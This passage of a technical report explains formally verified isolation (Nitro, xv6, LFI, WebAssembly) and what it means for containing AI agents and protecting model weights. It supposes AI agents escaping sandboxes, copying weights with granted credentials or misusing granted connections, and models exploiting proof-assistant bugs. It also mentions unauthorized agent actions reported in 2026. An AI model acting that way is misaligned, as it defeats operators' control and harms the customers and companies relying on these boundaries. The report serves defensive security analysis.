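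| Sandbox inside a process, such as a WebAssembly runtime | A library or plug-in from the program that uses it | Restrictions on the instructions that the library may contain |

Operators often layer these isolation methods. A bug in a lower layer can defeat all the layers above it. For example, a program that takes over the hypervisor can read every virtual machine on the computer. The higher layers are useful mainly because crossing them takes less time. Sotoudeh and Yedidia explain in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) that switching between processes is too slow for many uses, such as calling a third-party library.

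### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines. Its Nitro Hypervisor used to enforce the isolation between them while also handling device drivers and business logic, which made proofs about it difficult. According to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*, AWS therefore moved the isolation code into a small new component written in Rust, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create and when to run them, but it can no longer access their memory directly. It must send requests to the engine, which checks each one before acting on it.

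The engine's main means of control is memory translation. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, names the processor's "stage two" translation tables as the most important hardware feature the engine manages. The operating system inside a virtual machine has its own page tables, and the processor looks up each address they produce in a stage-two table to find the actual location in memory.

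Suppose virtual machines A and B each have a page numbered 5. A's stage-two table might map page 5 to real page 900, and B's might map it to real page 1,200. If no entry in B's table leads to page 900, no program in B can reach that page. Isolation then depends on the code that fills in these tables. It also depends on the engine erasing page 900 before B receives it, as the engine does whenever it reuses a virtual machine's memory.

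Three of the four properties that AWS lists as proved (functional correctness, memory safety and the absence of runtime errors) come from one kind of proof. Each verified operation has a contract in separation logic, and the proof shows that the operation always finishes and meets its contract. For example, one contract covers a virtual processor's request to be switched on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine must return the error `AlreadyOn` and leave the rest of the system's state unchanged.

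The fourth property, confidentiality and integrity, needs a different method. As in the example of the leaked PIN digit, the proof has to compare two cases that differ only in a secret. The property is called noninterference, and in simplified form it is:

s ≈ t  ⟹  step(s) ≈ step(t)

Here s ≈ t means that an observer cannot tell states s and t apart. For example, suppose a machine has a public register and a private one. Both registers hold 0 in state s, while in state t the public register holds 0 and the private one holds 1. For an observer who sees only the public register, s ≈ t. The machine then runs "if the private register is 1, set the public register to 1". Afterwards the public register holds 0 if the machine started in s and 1 if it started in t. The observer can work out the private value, so this program violates noninterference.

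AWS proved noninterference on an abstract model in which each request to the engine is a single step, and used refinement to connect the model to the contracts. Chong, Dockins and colleagues add that the property permits certain flows of information out of a virtual machine. Some of these flows are unavoidable, since a virtual machine that makes a request has to reveal what it is requesting. A reader needs the list of permitted flows to judge how strong the theorem is. Integrity means that an operation on one virtual machine leaves the private state of every other one unchanged.

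The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines of Isabelle when AWS announced the engine in December 2025. They had grown to 330,000 lines by June 2026, when the engine became available on all instances that use AWS's Graviton5 processor. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that an ordinary laptop checked a quarter of a million lines in half an hour.

### What the Nitro proof leaves out

So far, AWS has verified only part of one Nitro component, the Isolation Engine, though it calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. Its December announcement claimed functional correctness for "all operations", but Chong and colleagues describe a narrower scope: the core requests for managing virtual machines, power management, some utility requests, and part of the code that handles memory faults and similar events. The proof does not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or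 the management of PCI devices, which include most GPUs.

Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine's proof assumes the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS wrote the engine in a restricted subset of Rust and defined the meaning of that subset in Isabelle, so the definition has to match what the compiler produces. AWS has tested this match by generating executable code from its specifications. It used separate proofs in Iris and Verus for the engine's locks.

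Virtual machines can also leak information through shared hardware, for instance when one measures how another's activity slows down a cache. AWS addresses such side channels through design. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a policy of limiting which critical resources customers share. This is a sensible precaution, but separate from the four proved properties.

Outsiders cannot yet check much of this. AWS has published the general proof library it built for the project, but Saidi says only that AWS plans to release the engine's source and proofs to third parties. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed Nitro's security design, but Rama (2024) reported that review more than a year before AWS announced the engine.

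It is also unclear whether language models wrote any of the proofs. In their public accounts, AWS's researchers credit their own proof automation and do not mention models. Two of them, Hanno Becker and Dominic Mulligan, have built tools that let a model work inside Isabelle. In *AI and Isabelle*, Paulson, a co-author of the paper by Chong and colleagues, describes using these tools for mathematics.

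In one trial, Claude translated a geometry proof from another proof assistant. The proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500, and Paulson then cut it to 900. He argues that people should inspect generated proofs and make them readable, partly because a model might exploit a bug in the proof assistant. An independent checker reduces that risk, but his argument is still somewhat persuasive for an isolation boundary that many customers depend on.

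### Arbitrary programs on xv6

A kernel has to stay in control while it runs programs that nobody has examined. In the xv6 proof, Kaashoek and Zeldovich prove a theorem about this for any program, starting at any address, with any values in its registers and any bytes in its memory.

The proof relies on an invariant with three main parts:

- The processor is at the user privilege level, where it refuses instructions that would reconfigure the machine.
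- The page table gives the program access only to its own memory. In separation logic, the invariant owns every byte of that memory, so no kernel data can be among those bytes.
- Any error or interrupt sends the processor to the kernel's own handler.

The proof covers every instruction the processor might fetch. After each step, either the invariant still holds or the processor has entered the kernel's handler, which has a separate proof. By induction, the program can run for any length of time without corrupting the kernel.

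Working through every instruction showed that the first version of the invariant was too strict. It required the processor core to be awake, but an ordinary program can put the core to sleep with the RISC-V instruction `WRS.NTO`. This is harmless because the next timer interrupt returns control to the kernel, so Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the invariant to allow it.

Protecting the kernel does not protect a user's files, since a program can still delete them with a system call. Kaashoek and Zeldovich therefore added a sandbox to xv6, modelled on Linux's seccomp. The command `seccomp xx` runs the program `xx` without access to six system calls: `open`, `link`, `unlink`, `mkdir`, `mknod` and `kill`. Any process that `xx` starts has the same restrictions. The sandboxed program can still request memory, start other programs, and read and write files that were already open when it started.

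The theorem implies that a sandboxed program cannot change any file except through a file that was already open. It also cannot kill other processes. But it may keep its access to the console, where it could print a fake shell prompt. The theorem therefore allows any console output until the next restart.

The xv6 theorem's gaps on leaks and progress also apply to the sandbox. For example, the theorem would still hold if a sandboxed program used up all the memory and stopped anything else from running. Anyone can download the proof, but xv6 is a teaching system, so the result shows what is possible and is not a product an AI company could deploy.

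### The LFI verifier for ARM64

Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI) isolates code within a single process. The LLVM compiler project now documents it as a way to sandbox existing C and C++ libraries and device drivers, which usually need only recompiling. Each sandbox is a 4 GiB region of memory. Code inside it may do anything to that region but must not access the rest of the process.

LFI makes this easy to check by reserving two of the processor's registers. Register x21 always holds the address where the sandbox starts. Apart from accesses to the stack, nearly every read or write has to use the address in x18, and only one form of instruction may change x18. To read from the address in register x5, the compiled code does this:

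```asm
add x18, x21, w5, uxtw
ldr x0, [x18]
```

The name w5 refers to the lower 32 bits of x5. The first line adds them to the sandbox's start address and stores the result in x18, and the second reads from that address. Suppose the sandbox starts at 0x7_0000_0000 and a bug or an attack has put 0x9_0000_1234 in x5. The lower 32 bits are 0x0000_1234, so x18 becomes 0x7_0000_1234. The program may read the wrong data, but it still reads from inside its own sandbox.

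A modified compiler produces code in this form, but nobody has to trust the compiler. Before the code runs, a separate program, the LFI verifier, compares each instruction with a list of permitted ones and rejects the code if any is not on the list. Permitted instructions may appear in any order, so the sandbox is secure only if no instruction on the list can break out of it.

Earlier versions of LFI had this problem. Sotoudeh and Yedidia report that they had allowed certain instructions without realising that these could change registers in unexpected ways. Such details are easy to miss because ARM64 has so many instructions.

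To rule out further mistakes, they wrote an invariant in about 20 lines. For the simpler of LFI's two variants, it states that:

- x21 holds the start of the sandbox.
- x18 and the stack pointer are inside the sandbox or within 128 MiB of it.
- The next instruction is inside the sandbox.
- The return address is inside the sandbox or is one of three entry points to the LFI runtime, which handles requests such as sending data over a network.

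The 128 MiB margin is necessary because an instruction can use the stack pointer and then move it just past the edge of the sandbox. The runtime leaves the 4 GiB on each side of the sandbox unmapped, so the next access through that pointer stops the program.

For each permitted instruction, a solver assumes the invariant holds and proves that the instruction cannot successfully access memory outside the sandbox, and that afterwards either the program has stopped or the invariant still holds. This is the preservation check from the `fill` example, applied to one instruction instead of one pass through the loop. Because the check covers each instruction separately, it also covers every program made from them.

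A script went through all 2^32 possible ARM64 instructions, about 4.3 billion, to find the ones the LFI verifier accepts. A solver then checked each of these against a formal specification of the processor. This took about 20 hours on 160 processor cores for each variant of LFI. The check found no bugs in the current verifier, but it exposed missing details in LFI's written specification.

The project didn't need a language model to write proofs, because its designers had made the problem simple enough for a solver. They had removed some optimisations from LFI so that the verifier could check each instruction on its own. This approach doesn't carry over directly to x86-64 processors, where LFI has to permit too many combinations of instructions to check one by one.

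The proof does not cover the LFI runtime, so a bug there could still let sandboxed code manipulate the host program. Sotoudeh and Yedidia also left out race conditions, and removed parts of the processor specification for atomic instructions because their tools could not handle them.

### Verified WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which web browsers and some cloud services use to run untrusted code. A WebAssembly program can address only its own memory. A compiler turns it into machine code for a particular processor, and a runtime handles its requests for outside resources. A bug in the compiler or the runtime could let the program escape the sandbox.

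Isabelle proofs cover the definition of WebAssembly and the soundness of its type system, but they do not cover the machine code that a compiler produces from WebAssembly programs.

There are two ways to verify that compiled code stays in its sandbox. One is to check the compiler's output each time, as the LFI verifier does. VeriWasm does this for WebAssembly, and the cloud company Fastly used it in production to check customers' code. VeriWasm became part of the Lucet compiler, which its maintainers have since retired. The other way is to prove once that everything the compiler produces is safe, which researchers have done for an experimental compiler called vWasm. Researchers have also built a verified runtime, WaVe.

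These results concern different tools, so together they are not a proof of one complete system. An operator choosing a WebAssembly runtime should ask which parts have been verified, because a proof about the language definition would not reveal a compiler bug.

Speed and compatibility may matter as much as proof. In a talk published by LLVM (2025), LFI's developers report that one way of running WebAssembly on ARM64 had an average overhead of 37.5 per cent on a standard set of benchmarks. They have reported about 7 per cent for LFI on the benchmarks that it could run. Both figures come from LFI's own developers and may not cover the same programs. The developers also point out that WebAssembly has very limited support for instructions that process several numbers at once, and none for handwritten assembly. Fast numerical libraries often use both. However, the same WebAssembly program can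 run on many kinds of processor.

### The case for proving the boundary

Anthropic's work on SQLite and the fuzz-tested libraries suggests that language models have made bugs easier to find. Not all of these bugs are exploitable, but attackers can run similar searches. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs, whereas fixing them one at a time does not show how many remain.

Kathleen Fisher of the research institute RAND and Byron Cook of AWS argue in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that formal methods could protect critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI. AWS sells verified services, so Cook has a commercial interest in the argument. Their argument is for formal methods in general and does not settle how much an AI company should spend on isolation.

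Isolation is a good place to start because the requirement, "one customer cannot read another's memory", is easy to state and unlikely to change. The formal version is longer, but LFI's invariant still takes only about 20 lines. Much existing software is harder to specify because its behaviour is undocumented.

A single verified sandbox or hypervisor can protect people from a large amount of unverified software. If an AI agent's Python interpreter contains a memory bug, code that exploits the bug still has to escape the sandbox or hypervisor. The operator therefore doesn't need to verify the interpreter or every library the agent might install.

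### Accelerators, management software and granted access

The strongest objection is that the Nitro proof does not cover much of the path that a large model's weights take. The weights are in the accelerator's memory while the model runs, and AWS gives virtual machines direct access to GPUs and other accelerators through a pass-through connection. The proof does not yet cover PCI device management, and it does not cover GPU drivers or the software inside the GPU.

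Encryption can protect some of that path. Rama reports that AWS planned to work with Nvidia to extend Nitro's encryption to GPUs. This would make intercepted data unreadable, but the accelerator would still have to compute on decrypted weights, and encryption does not prove that the accelerator's software is correct.

The engine currently runs on Graviton5, a general-purpose processor, so it is better suited to running model-written code or separating customers' ordinary workloads than to protecting the weights of a large model on a GPU.

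Another gap is the management software, which creates virtual machines, stores keys and decides who may use them. If an intruder gains control of it, the isolation engine may correctly carry out a harmful but permitted request. AWS says its operators can reach the system only through authenticated and audited interfaces that give no access to customers' workloads. According to AWS slides (2026), its service terms also restrict operator access. Customers can hold AWS to those terms legally, but the proof does not cover them.

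An isolation proof also does not stop a program from using access that somebody has granted it. In the xv6 sandbox, for example, a program can't open a file, but if the user starts it with an important file already open for writing, it can overwrite that file without violating the theorem. Similarly, an agent with a password for the server that stores the weights can copy them without breaking out of its virtual machine. According to the developers concerned, several unauthorized actions by AI agents disclosed in 2026 resulted from misconfigured tests.

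The table applies these points to particular threats. It assumes that the proof covers the boundary in question and that its assumptions hold.

| Threat | What a proved boundary does |
|---|---|
| Code that a model wrote exploits a memory bug in the isolation layer | Prevents it, for the operations that the proof covers |
| A customer reads data left in reused memory | Prevents it for ordinary memory if the proof covers erasure, as Nitro's does |
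| A program attacks a GPU driver | Does not prevent it, unless the driver is confined behind the boundary |
| One customer learns another's secrets from timing | Does not prevent it unless the proof includes timing |
| A program uses up the machine's memory or processor time | Does not prevent it unless the proof includes limits on use |
| An intruder copies the weights with a valid password | Does not prevent it |
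| An agent misuses a network connection that it was given | Does not prevent it |

A proof of isolation is most useful to an operator who runs untrusted code from many customers on shared machines, where one bug in the boundary could expose every customer. It is less useful to a company that runs only its own model on its own machines. That company would probably gain more from limiting which people and programs can read the weights, and from checking what each agent can access before it starts.
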